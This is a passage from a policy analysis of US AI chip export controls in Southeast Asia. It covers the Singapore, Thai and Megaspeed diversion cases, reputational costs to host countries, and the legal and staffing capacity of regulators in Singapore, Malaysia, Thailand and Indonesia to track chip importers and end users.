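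In June 2026, analysts at the Malaysian bank RHB considered the risk manageable. They argued in Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm* that Malaysia's main data-centre builders mostly serve large cloud companies from outside China, and that Microsoft alone had bought about 370 acres in Johor. They expected any damage to fall on subcontractors, especially the electrical and mechanical firms that work for Chinese clients. In November, a Shanghai-based source who had managed a Malaysian data-centre project was much more pessimistic, telling Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

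RHB and the Shanghai source could both be right, because RHB was looking at the order books of large builders and the Shanghai source was describing electricity contracts. RHB wrote before the November rule, in response to the narrower guidance of May, and the exemption for US-headquartered firms has since strengthened its case for projects like Microsoft's. In the contracts the Shanghai source described, operators had signed up for large amounts of power to fix the price early, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients. Some expected to profit even if they later paid a penalty for not using the power.

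The "up to half" figure, which is one anonymous person's estimate, therefore seems to hold only if every Chinese reservation fails and nobody else takes the space. If some of those contracts were speculative from the start, part of the capacity would not have been built whatever the US rules were. A government that counts all of that capacity as a loss from export controls is again treating planned capacity as if it were live.

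Better evidence should arrive in 2027. Garcia Herrero suggests watching the price of renting AI chips, Malaysia's server imports, new project approvals, cancelled leases, US licences for Chinese tenants, and whether American cloud companies take over the space that Chinese tenants leave. The last may matter most to a host country, which loses very little if a company such as Microsoft rents an empty hall within a few months.

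## Judging what a diversion case costs a country's reputation

An accusation of diversion against one company can cost its host country business unconnected to that company. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company whose troubles unsettled lenders in November 2026, was building a large data centre at Kota Tinggi in Malaysia. If it never finishes the building, that loss comes from the company's own case. Malaysia would bear a reputational cost if banks became wary of the country and charged more for a loan to a Malaysian operator that had never dealt with Megaspeed.

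### From one company's case to a country's cost

In the usual account, officials or journalists publicise an allegation against a company, and police in the United States and the host country investigate. BIS then puts the company on the Entity List. If BIS decides that other companies in the country are also a risk, it requires licences for exports to the whole country, and suppliers, lenders and investors become cautious about all companies there.

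All of these things happened in Southeast Asia in 2025 and 2026. The evidence that one caused the next is uneven:

- **Publicity and investigation.** The order is often the reverse of the usual account. In all three cases below, investigators were at work before the public heard anything.
- **Investigation and listing.** This link is documented for Megaspeed, because BIS published its reason for listing the company.
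- **A company's case and country-wide licensing.** This link is inferred. BIS cites diversion risk in the five countries, and Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes the American goal as cracking down on companies like Megaspeed. But Brazil is one of the five, and none of the companies BIS listed with Megaspeed is Brazilian.
- **Licensing and caution.** This is well documented. Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026) attributes Nvidia's halt on server shipments to the tighter export rules, and lenders have asked borrowers about licences. It is only an inference that they also distrust the country itself.

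### The Singapore server prosecutions

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia. Police carried out raids on 26 February 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day: Singaporeans Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, and Chinese national Li Ming. The Star's *Singapore arrests three in case linked to Nvidia server fraud* (2025) reports that police were investigating 22 people and companies in all. A court later set bail between S$600,000 and S$1 million.

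Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, told reporters that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He could not say whether the servers had gone any further, and said only that they "may contain" Nvidia chips.

The case has grown since then. In April 2026, prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, chief financial officer of the Aperia group of companies, where Wei was chief executive and Woon was head of sales. The main allegation in the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) is that between November 2023 and February 2025, the three falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly misled Supermicro twice in November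 2023 about his own company's plans. Police seized about S$1 million and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, for which Wei allegedly used S$38 million in criminal proceeds.

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe over 917 servers that two companies linked to him had bought from Aperia in 41 transactions. They allege that Shi had reason to believe the servers were proceeds of Aperia's fraud. That brought the total charged to five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

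There had apparently been no verdict by then. Wei has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers told Alkhatib (2026, *Nvidia chips case*) that he and the Aperia companies would contest every charge. They asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux" and the rules of several countries that applied to the sales.

The fraud charges are about lies to suppliers, so a court could convict without deciding whether any chips reached China, or acquit even if thousands did. The verdicts are therefore unlikely to show how many chips were diverted through Singapore.

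Suspicion of Singapore predated the prosecutions. AsiaOne reports that US lawmakers had singled out the country in a letter in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model. Nvidia's billing may have contributed to the suspicion. The company billed many customers through Singapore, but a trade minister told Parliament that products physically delivered there brought in less than 1% of its revenue.

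### The Bangkok company

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two other men with diverting servers to China through an unnamed Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1". On 8 May Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cited anonymous sources who identified the firm as OBON, which is based in Bangkok. Supermicro sold OBON $2.5 billion of servers, some of which allegedly went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

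The story hurt Thailand more than an ordinary smuggling case would have, because OBON had helped create Siam AI, which is central to Thailand's national AI programme and was the country's first official Nvidia cloud partner. Siam AI's chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, had run OBON until at least May 2024.

Ratanaphon told Bloomberg that he had left OBON when he started Siam AI, and that Siam AI was not involved. Alibaba denied any business relationship with OBON or Supermicro and denied ever using banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. Reuters said it could not immediately verify Bloomberg's story (*US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

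As of May, US authorities had not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of anything, and all three defendants had pleaded not guilty. That may have partly changed. *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026), an October article on a minor technology site, mentions a Supermicro contractor's conviction for smuggling Nvidia servers to China. Such a conviction would make the smuggling more credible, but it would not establish what OBON knew or what Alibaba received.

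The allegation grew stronger as people repeated it. A day after Bloomberg's story appeared, Thairath Online's *Bloomberg Reveals U.S. Suspects Thailand as Transit Point* (2026) made the country the suspect in its headline. Fulcrum's later commentary, *The US-China AI Chip War*, states that US authorities "publicly flagged" the Bangkok firm, which contradicts Bloomberg's account. A government that wants to limit the damage should therefore correct the record early, while journalists are still checking the original story.

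### Megaspeed

Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming company and became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. How much of that hardware reached China, if any, is unknown.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). Singapore opened its own in February 2025 after similar concerns about false declarations. It did not know of the American interest until 24 June 2025, when BIS agents and Singapore police visited Megaspeed to check what had happened to its chips. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month.

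Singapore's police impounded the passport of Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who had led Megaspeed. In February 2026 they concluded they had too little evidence to charge her over the company's declarations, and she left the country. Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, reports that the police gave her a stern warning for playing down her role. Her formal position was confusing, since Liang dates her time as director from March to November 2023, while the US departments call her the chief executive as of June 2025.

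The public heard little of this until late October 2026, when much of the coverage was about Nvidia.

On 23 November BIS put seven companies on the Entity List: three in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. Six are Megaspeed, its parent and its subsidiaries. The seventh is Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba-owned company in Singapore that had a financial arrangement with one of the subsidiaries. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply them.

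The evidence behind the listing is limited. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say that any diversion had occurred. A committee of officials makes these decisions without a trial. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but its statement of 16 November announced no charges. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began. Megaspeed says its business was lawful and has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips and review its compliance.

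These are the main dates in the three cases.

| | Singapore servers | Bangkok company | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation under way by | February 2025 | August 2025 | 2024 in the US, February 2025 in Singapore |
| Supply to the company | No reported cut-off | BIS requested a halt around August 2025 | Nvidia stopped selling in June 2025 |
| Wide publicity | February 2025 | May 2026 | October and November 2026 |
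| Entity List | Not in the November 2026 additions | Not in the November 2026 additions | 23 November 2026 |
| Licences for the whole country | 21 months after the publicity | 6 months after | Within a month |

BIS announced country-wide licensing on 16 November and listed Megaspeed a week later, so the listing can't have caused the licensing. The investigation could have, since US officials had known about the company for two years.

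### Comparing before and after

A government can judge the damage by comparing three things before and after a case: how the United States licenses chips for the country, what finance its companies can get, and how American officials behave. The dividing date depends on who is reacting. In the Megaspeed case, the date for BIS is in 2024, but lenders mostly learned about the case in the autumn of 2026, so their date is later.

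US licensing treatment of Singapore got no worse in the year after the first arrests. In that time the United States dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's import ceilings, and its draft rule of July 2025 did not name Singapore. BIS issued its guidance on Chinese-owned buyers about three weeks after the OBON story, but the guidance applies worldwide, so it is weak evidence that Thailand was penalized. According to Bloomberg, the United States had already planned or considered chip controls on Thailand three times without going ahead. The worst change for both Singapore and Thailand came in November 2026, and it applied to Indonesia and Brazil too.

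**Finance and trade.** Thailand's data-centre imports were still surging in October 2026, five months after the OBON story. Malaysia's apparent third-quarter drop in approved investment came before Megaspeed became notorious, so the scandal can't explain it. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa in November that capital "has not fled the market", but that investors had become choosier about projects that depended on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply with the US rules. He was describing investors' fear of those rules. If they had lost faith in Malaysia as a whole, they should also have been avoiding projects with American tenants.

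**Official conduct.** Useful signs include how quickly American agencies answer requests for evidence, whether they still carry out joint checks, and how long licences take. The record for Singapore doesn't show a clear decline. Koh reports that Singapore asked the US in July 2025 to help get Supermicro to cooperate, repeated the request several times from September, and received "limited information or assistance". This was more than a year before the scandal. Afterwards, the two governments committed to further discussions, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

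November 2026 is a particularly bad month for this kind of comparison because a fall in lending to Malaysia in December could have any of several causes. Nvidia lost its chief executive on 12 November, Singapore charged Shi on the 13th, the new rule took effect on the 19th, BIS listed Megaspeed on the 23rd, and news of Nvidia's shipment halt came on the 26th. Data-centre lending had already stretched banks. On 30 November, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that a server found in Shanghai with banned chips had originally been shipped to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026).

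One way to separate the effect of a diversion case from that of the export rule is to compare countries that faced the same rule but not the same scandal. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the interest margin on data-centre loans rises from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points in a country with a diversion case, and from 2.0 to 2.5 in a country without one. If the rule affected both equally, it accounts for 0.5 points of the increase and the case for the other 0.3. Brazil is the obvious comparison for Malaysia, though its banks and tenants are different. The method will also understate the damage if the scandal made lenders nervous about every country on the list.

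A better test may be to look at the US-headquartered operators in Malaysia that don't need the new licences. If their borrowing costs there rise faster than those of similar operators in, say, Japan, the licence requirement can't be the direct reason, and distrust of Malaysia becomes a much more plausible one. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

There is already some evidence that the cases mattered to suppliers separately from the rule. On 1 July 2026, four and a half months before the country-wide licences, Chen (2026) reported in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* that investigations of Supermicro had led Nvidia to check server sales more strictly.

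### The risk of looking like an enforcer of American law

A government can also damage its reputation by cooperating too visibly with the United States. Fulcrum warns that countries which go too far in complying with American controls may alienate Beijing and lose an important source of capital for data centres. Malaysia has a large amount of this capital at stake. But the warning is a prediction, and none of the three cases clearly shows China retaliating against a host country.

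Singapore has tried to avoid the problem by treating the matter as fraud under its own law. Shanmugam stressed that the tip-off behind the 2025 investigation did not come from a government, and the Home Affairs Ministry made the same point about Megaspeed in 2026. But his position was not fully neutral, because he also expected companies in Singapore to take account of other countries' "unilateral export controls" and said the government would not let them use their association with Singapore to get around those controls. Because the principle applied to all trading partners, Singapore can present it as protecting its own business environment.

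Malaysia has had to balance more openly between the US and China. Seer and Tseng recount in *Courting the "compute neutrals"* that Malaysia signed cooperation agreements with China in April 2025 and a month later, after new BIS guidance, distanced itself from a plan to use Huawei's AI chips in a national project.

The November rule favours American operators over local ones, so voters may object that a government enforcing American rules energetically is helping foreign companies against its own. Thailand faces a further difficulty because Ratanaphon is a nephew of the former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra. Opponents could call an inquiry into OBON a political attack, or the lack of one a political favour.

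### Whether prosecuting protects a reputation

The argument against prosecuting is that it publicizes the problem. Seer and Tseng cite the Singapore arrests as evidence that Chinese companies had rebuilt a "black compute network" abroad, although Shanmugam had said he did not know where the servers ended up. *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) reports Wei's plea and also describes Singapore as an emerging hub for illicit chips. Long prosecutions make this worse. Singapore announced new charges in April, July and November 2026 and still has no verdict.

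Counting cases is also unfair to countries that look for them. If one country has 10 diversions a year and detects half, while its neighbour has 40 and detects one in twenty, the first will have five public cases and the second two. The stricter country will look worse even though its problem is smaller. Foreign officials who know the region may correct for this, but headline writers and credit committees often won't.

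On the other hand, Fulcrum judges Singapore to be in a significantly stronger position than its neighbours because of its established controls, and its prosecutions presumably contribute to that. Prosecutions are also good evidence against the charge that a country tolerates evasion, and the United States threatens to punish such tolerance with penalties much heavier than chip licence requirements.

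The November rule does not clearly support either view. Singapore had prosecuted for 21 months and got the same licence requirement as Thailand, whose government had declined to comment on the OBON story. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) describes a prosecution in Taiwan, which is not on the list of five. But the United States depends on Taiwan's chip factories, so it had other reasons to spare Taiwan. Prosecuting evidently does not secure an exemption. It is impossible to tell from these cases whether it prevented something worse.

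I would still expect prosecution to be the better choice for a country already under suspicion, because silence is rarely available.

An American indictment and a news story made the OBON allegations public, and the Thai government did not control when either appeared. A country that nobody suspects has a harder time deciding whether to bring its first case, because the case will draw attention immediately but earn the country credit only later, if the courts convict.

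A government can also protect itself by keeping a dated record of its requests to other countries. When the decision to let Alice Huang leave in February 2026 looked bad nine months later, the Home Affairs Ministry could answer that its police had lacked evidence and that it had been asking the Americans for help since 7 July 2025.

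## Checking what regulators have the law, staff and information to do

Regulatory capacity is the legal powers, staff, information and skills a state can use to apply a rule. US officials may find it hard to distinguish a government that can't find diverted chips from one that doesn't want to look for them, so capacity affects a country's standing with the United States. It also matters before a government announces a new permit, because a permit that nobody checks mostly burdens honest companies.

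An official can take stock by answering five questions in order:

1. Does the country's law cover AI chips?
2. Does it reach imports, transfers inside the country and remote use, or only goods that leave?
3. Which agency is responsible, and how many licensing officers and inspectors does it have?
4. What records does the agency hold, and can it demand more?
5. What penalties can the state impose, and has it imposed them?

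Checking the law, staff and information in that order saves work. For instance, if the law doesn't cover a Chinese tenant's use of a server, hiring inspectors won't help until the legislature changes the law.

### Whether the law covers AI chips

Strategic trade control laws usually include a list of goods that need a permit, defined by technical specifications, and a catch-all clause. The clause covers other goods if the exporter knows or suspects that someone will use them for weapons of mass destruction. American chip controls fit neither part well. The United States set its TPP threshold alone, while most countries copy their lists from agreements among many governments. And most Chinese buyers want the chips for commercial AI, which has no obvious link to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

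Singapore's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002) lets a minister list any goods that have both civilian and military uses, so Singapore could add AI chips without a new law. The current list took effect on 1 December 2025 and follows the European Union's 2024 list and those of the main multilateral groups (Feroz, 2025, *Updates to Singapore’s Strategic Trade Controls*). Singapore Customs' *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025) contrasts this system with the "unilateral" controls of other countries. A chip that needs a US licence therefore needs a Singaporean permit only if it also meets a specification on Singapore's list. Some AI servers may meet one, because the list has broad entries for electronics and encryption equipment, but an exporter would have to check each model.

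Malaysia has a rule specifically for AI chips, but its legal basis is weaker than the announcement suggested. A statement by the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), required a permit for all such shipments from July 2025. But the ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, the catch-all clause, which requires 30 days' notice from an exporter who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect misuse. A summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, also ties the duty to what the exporter knows or believes.

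The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010*, which became the Act, defines unlisted items as those that may be used in a "restricted activity", and restricted activities all concern weapons of mass destruction. Parliament has since amended the Act, but if that definition still stands, a trader who sends H100s to a Chinese online shop could argue that the catch-all doesn't apply, though a court might well disagree. The minister could remove the doubt by adding the chips to Malaysia's list, which under the bill takes only an order in the government gazette. According to The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations*, the ministry was still reviewing that step when it introduced the permit.

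Thailand's main law is a 2019 act on trade in items related to weapons of mass destruction, which the Department of Foreign Trade administers. Its title suggests the same difficulty as Malaysia's catch-all clause. Indonesia has spread its controls across trade, customs, nuclear and chemical rules and has had no single strategic trade law. Fulcrum's *Will Southeast Asian Countries Pass the US’ Heightened Export Controls?*, an early 2025 commentary, notes that some Southeast Asian countries had no such law and argues that one would help businesses by making clear what they may sell.

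### What the law reaches

The Singaporean and Malaysian laws are narrower than the American rules. They control exports, transit, transhipment (moving goods from one ship or aircraft to another on the way to a third country), brokering and the transmission of technology. Neither makes it an offence to import a chip without a permit or to hand it to another local company.

Renting out computing power seems to fall outside the technology provisions of both Singapore's law and the Malaysian bill, unless the operator also provides controlled software. According to Singapore Customs' *Scope of Control*, a company needs a permit to make controlled technology available on a computer in Singapore to someone abroad. The Malaysian bill also covers access by people inside Malaysia. But "technology" in both means information for making or using goods, including software, and a customer who rents an H100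 gets the results of its calculations, not information about how to build one. BIS reasoned similarly about cloud computing in 2009.

A June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix*, illustrates this gap. Chinese engineers carried hard drives of training data into Malaysian data centres and trained AI models there on restricted American chips. No chip left Malaysia, so even a perfectly enforced export permit would not have stopped them.

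Singapore also has a gap in its controls on brokering. This matters because Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, mostly for chips that never entered the country, according to Tham (2026) in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. A Singapore company that arranges a sale from Malaysia to China is a broker under the Act, but it must register only if the goods are of a type the minister has specified. Feroz's presentation shows that these are a few categories of military goods. The Act does not restrict brokering of AI servers unless there is a link to weapons of mass destruction.

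Goods that do pass through Singapore may also need no permit. Feroz explains that transit and transhipment require a permit for certain listed items, and for other strategic goods only if they stay in a free trade zone for more than 21 days for air cargo or 45 days for sea cargo. A server transferred between planes over a weekend may therefore need no permit, even if exporting the same server from a Singapore warehouse would require one.

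### Agencies and staff

In Singapore, the customs service both issues permits and checks shipments. Malaysia divides this work among several bodies. The minister appoints a Strategic Trade Controller, and the Strategic Trade Secretariat receives notices about AI chips. Slides from MITI (2016) show that partner agencies license particular goods, including the communications commission for telecommunications and electronics. Police, customs, the maritime agency and the same commission enforce the law. A stocktake should ask which of these bodies would visit a data centre, because each of the four enforcement agencies may expect another to go.

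Staff numbers are much harder for outsiders to find. Singapore Customs' *Enforcement* describes audits of past shipments, physical examinations at the border and in free trade zones, and targeting based on intelligence, but does not give the number of officers. A government can count its own officers, and should separately count those who can recognise an AI server or read a hosting contract.

A country can also estimate how many inspectors it needs. Malaysia, for example, has approved 117 data-centre projects. Suppose inspectors visit each one twice a year, and each visit takes 15 days of staff time, including preparation and the report. That makes 117 × 2 × 15 = 3,510 days a year. If each inspector has 200 working days a year for this, Malaysia would need about 18 inspectors. The number would be lower at first, since many of the projects aren't running yet.

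Eighteen inspectors is a small unit for a national government. A lack of skill is probably the greater obstacle, because an inspector who can count servers may not be able to tell what a tenant is running on them, and data centres compete to hire the people who can.

Countries whose regulators lack the skills to carry out checks can let foreign inspectors in. Singapore did this at Megaspeed in 2025, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that the government could arrange such checks again. This gives the United States the evidence it wants and the host country access to expertise, although the host's own regulators learn less about how to inspect.

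### Records

Regulators get most of their records from permits. Malaysia requires anyone who exports, tranships, transits or brokers strategic items to obtain a permit or registration and keep records of the transactions (MITI, 2015). Singapore's Act imposes a similar duty and lets senior officers demand information or documents, by written notice, from anyone who may know about a controlled transfer. Refusing can bring a fine of up to S$10,000 or six months in prison. The fine is small for a company with millions of dollars of servers at stake, so the prison term is the main deterrent.

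Singapore has also improved the information it collects. Singapore Customs' *Full Declaration of Product Information in Permit Applications* (2025), a circular issued on 14 October, asks traders to state the brand, model, supplier and end use of their goods. If traders comply, officials can search for a particular Nvidia server instead of guessing from the value of a shipment. Traders can still lie, however, and the defendants in the Singapore server case are accused of lying to their suppliers about this kind of information.

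The list of controlled goods also affects what information Singapore may share. Under the Act, officials can pass information they collected under these powers to a foreign investigator only if the offence involves strategic goods or something usable for weapons of mass destruction. The disclosure must also be unlikely to harm Singapore's essential interests, and the foreign authority must use the information only for that case. If a chip is not on the list, officials may be unable to share such information with American investigators under the Act, although other laws on legal assistance may allow it.

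### Penalties and their use

Singapore sets maximum penalties for exporting strategic goods without a permit, while Malaysia sets minimum ones. In Singapore, a first offence can bring a fine of up to S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater, and up to two years in prison. For servers worth S$100 million, the fine could reach S$300 million. Under Malaysia's 2010 bill, a person who knowingly exports listed civilian goods without a permit faces at least ten years in prison or a fine of at least RM10 million, and a company faces a fine of at least RM20 million. A person who did so unknowingly would still face at least five years in prison or a fine of at least RM5 million. Such high minimums may make prosecutors reluctant to charge a careless exporter.

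Singapore has enforced its strategic goods law, but mainly in cases involving military goods. The cases Singapore Customs highlights include a freight company fined for exporting military connectors as ordinary ones, and two people jailed for 9 and 18 months for brokering arms to Syria. None concerns AI chips. In the server case, prosecutors used general criminal law, and Stratfor's *Singapore* (2026) reports that the charges of July 2026 were for fraud and money laundering. A stocktake of the strategic goods law alone would therefore have underestimated what Singapore could do.

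The table sets out the four countries' legal positions.

| Country | Main law and lead agency | AI chips | What the law reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002; Singapore Customs | Only if they meet an entry on the general list | Export, transit and transhipment; limited brokering; not imports, local transfers or rented computing |
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010; Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry | Permit since July 2025, based on the catch-all clause | Export, transit, transhipment and brokering; not imports, local transfers or rented computing |
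| Thailand | 2019 act on items related to weapons of mass destruction; Department of Foreign Trade | No rule aimed at them in the act | Mainly goods and technology leaving or passing through the country |
| Indonesia | No single law; several ministries | No dedicated strategic trade rule | Depends on the type of goods |

### Malaysia's request for the importers' names

In the two weeks after the November rule, Malaysia learned how limited its records were. On 18 November 2026, its government was asking Washington for clarification and planned to notify the 117 approved projects once it had official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The next day, the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told Parliament that Malaysia would conduct its own review. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) report in *Malaysia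 to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that local authorities would determine whether anyone had re-exported chips that entered or passed through the country, and whether the shipments complied with Malaysian law.

Such a review needs a list of imports, which Malaysia didn't have. On 1 December the minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked in Parliament how the Americans expected Malaysia to enforce their rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He said Malaysia had proposed that the United States supply a list. The Star's *US must list Nvidia chip importers in M'sia* (2026) reports that he wanted the names of companies and data-centre operators. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) also attributes the request to the authorities' lack of proper records of chip customers.

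The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), the fullest account, reports that neither regulators nor customs officials had complete records of Nvidia's data-centre customers in Malaysia. If it received the names, the government would track shipments in a public registry and check that nobody had sent the processors on to restricted markets. Meanwhile, the government had ordered operators at the 117 projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven companies that BIS had just put on the Entity List.

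Compliance with that order was hard to check because Malaysia did not know which operators or traders had bought which chips. It did know the names of seven companies, which the United States had published, and the operators, whose projects it had approved.

Export permits can't fill this gap, because they record only the exporters who apply, and smugglers generally don't. For example, if a country imports 10,000 chips, issues permits to export 1,000, and then finds 8,500 in its data centres, its inspectors can tell that 500 are missing. Without the import figure, they would find the same 8,500 chips and have no reason to think anything was wrong.

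The United States may not have had a complete list to give. Until 19 November, most sales to Malaysian-owned companies needed no American licence, so BIS often had no application on file. Nvidia and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro probably have better records of those sales, though a trader may have resold the goods since. The licences and reports that the November rule requires should give BIS much more information from now on. But American law limits what BIS may disclose about licence applications, so Malaysia may need a formal agreement to see the names.

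Malaysia could also collect some of this information itself. The government could ask importers to give the brand and model of each server in the customs declarations they already file, as Singapore did in 2025. This would not cover past imports, but the government could begin to fill that gap by demanding invoices from the 117 projects. The 2010 bill provides for notices requiring disclosure of information, although officials would need to confirm that they can use them for imports. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the government was considering a new law, which could settle whether they have that power.

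The request itself had a sound legal basis, since the bill lets the Controller seek help from any government in carrying out the Act.

### What the international scores measure

Officials who want a quicker comparison can use international indices. The best known on this subject is the Peddling Peril Index, in which the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, ranks about 200 countries on their trade controls. It scores them in five areas: international commitments, legislation, ability to monitor and detect strategic trade, ability to prevent proliferation financing (paying for weapons programmes), and enforcement. The total is a reasonable guide to whether a country could stop a shipment of centrifuge parts.

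A country's total score on a strategic trade control index is a poor guide to whether its officials could find a Chinese tenant in a data centre. Singapore deserves credit for its transit controls, its catch-all clause and its prosecutions of arms brokers, but officials could not learn from any of these who is renting a cluster. A country with no strategic trade law but a strict data-centre licence might score badly and still know much more about its chips. The sub-scores on monitoring and enforcement are more useful than the overall rank, but they mostly concern cargo.

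UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups, including controls on exports, transit and end users. A UN committee keeps a table for each country showing which of these measures its law includes and which penalties apply. Officials can use the tables to find the relevant statutes and compare their scope. The tables have a similar limit, since they may list laws that nobody has enforced in years, and the committee doesn't intend them as a measure of compliance.

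General technology rankings are an even less direct measure of regulatory capacity, because a government can use AI well without knowing who imports the chips. CSIS notes that Singapore ranked second in the world for government AI readiness, while Laos ranked 137th and Myanmar 143rd. Those gaps do suggest that neighbouring countries would struggle to apply one demanding standard.

### Is the problem capacity or will?

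Gerald Mako argues in a Fulcrum commentary on the chip war that for many Southeast Asian governments "the real constraint is not political will but institutional capacity". He writes that several regulators lack the expertise and resources to trace ownership through layers of holding companies and monitor how tenants use fast-growing data centres. He gives no figures for staff or budgets, so his claim rests on how difficult the work is.

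Johari told Parliament that the state didn't know who was importing the chips, and he asked the United States for the importers' names. A minister who wanted to hide diversion would be unlikely to do either, especially the second. Tracing is also hard, even for American officials with far larger budgets.

The claim is weaker for the simpler tasks. One way to separate capacity from will is to look for useful, easy steps that a government had the power to take but didn't. A shortage of means is a poor explanation for those. Malaysia's minister could list AI chips by order, and its customs service could ask importers for a brand and model. Neither step needs a large staff. Yet Malaysia introduced its export permit in July 2025 and didn't ask for the importers' names until more than sixteen months later.

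Malaysia's delay reflects an understandable lack of will, though not necessarily bad faith. The trade was mostly legal, and keeping a register for another country's benefit would have annoyed investors, so Malaysia had little reason to want the information until the United States threatened consequences for lacking it.

Singapore shows that capacity alone isn't enough. It has an experienced customs service and a record of prosecutions, but Wong said that it does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it will act against companies that use Singapore to get around them. Mako could reply that he regards Singapore as an exception, and his claim is only about "many" governments. Malaysia has also taken a position that more inspectors would not change. On the day of Johari's request, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia would enforce its export laws but would not accept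 conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing in chip production there.

Capacity and will are also hard to separate over longer periods, because governments decide how many inspectors to hire and which laws to propose. A ministry that lacks trained staff in December 2026 can't do much about it by the February licence deadline, so capacity is a real limit in the short term. If it still lacks those staff in 2029, after three budgets, the government has probably chosen other priorities.

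Mako's claim therefore seems right about ownership and end use in the short run, but much less convincing about import records and the scope of the law. Malaysia's request could provide a better test. Missing information was the main obstacle if Malaysian officials start visiting the importers once the United States hands over the names, but not if they receive the names and do nothing.

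## Tracing who owns and who uses the chips

A list of importers would show Malaysia only the first party in a chain of owners and users. An importer may sell its servers to a data-centre operator, which rents them to a tenant, which resells computing time to customers abroad. The US rules depend largely on who the end user is and who owns that user, so an operator or regulator has to trace the whole chain, and do so again whenever a party changes.

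Suppose a company registered in Singapore rents 500 H100s at a data centre in Johor and another 300 at a second site nearby. The company's only shareholder is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a technology company in China. The data centre operator has met two managers from the Singapore office and knows nothing about the rest.

### The buyer and the tenant

The company that bought the chips and the company that rents them are often different, and the operator needs to identify both. Server makers have the purchase orders, the operator has the lease, and Singapore's company register lists the tenant's address, directors and date of formation. A careful checker asks for all of these records and a signed statement of who will use the machines, then compares the serial numbers on the invoices with those in the racks.

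The signed statement is the weakest of these documents because the signer can lie, as the defendants in the Singapore server case allegedly did. Serial numbers and bank records are harder to fake. Warning signs include a tenant company founded only months earlier that orders tens of millions of dollars' worth of servers, a payment from a company that isn't named in the contract, and a data hall with fewer machines than the invoices list.

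Selling through a distributor can also hide the real buyer without anyone lying, if the supplier records the distributor as its customer and doesn't check who buys from it. *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's reading of the May 2026 guidance, suggests that exporters review their distributor relationships and identify a customer's parent company and headquarters before they ship.

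### The ultimate parent

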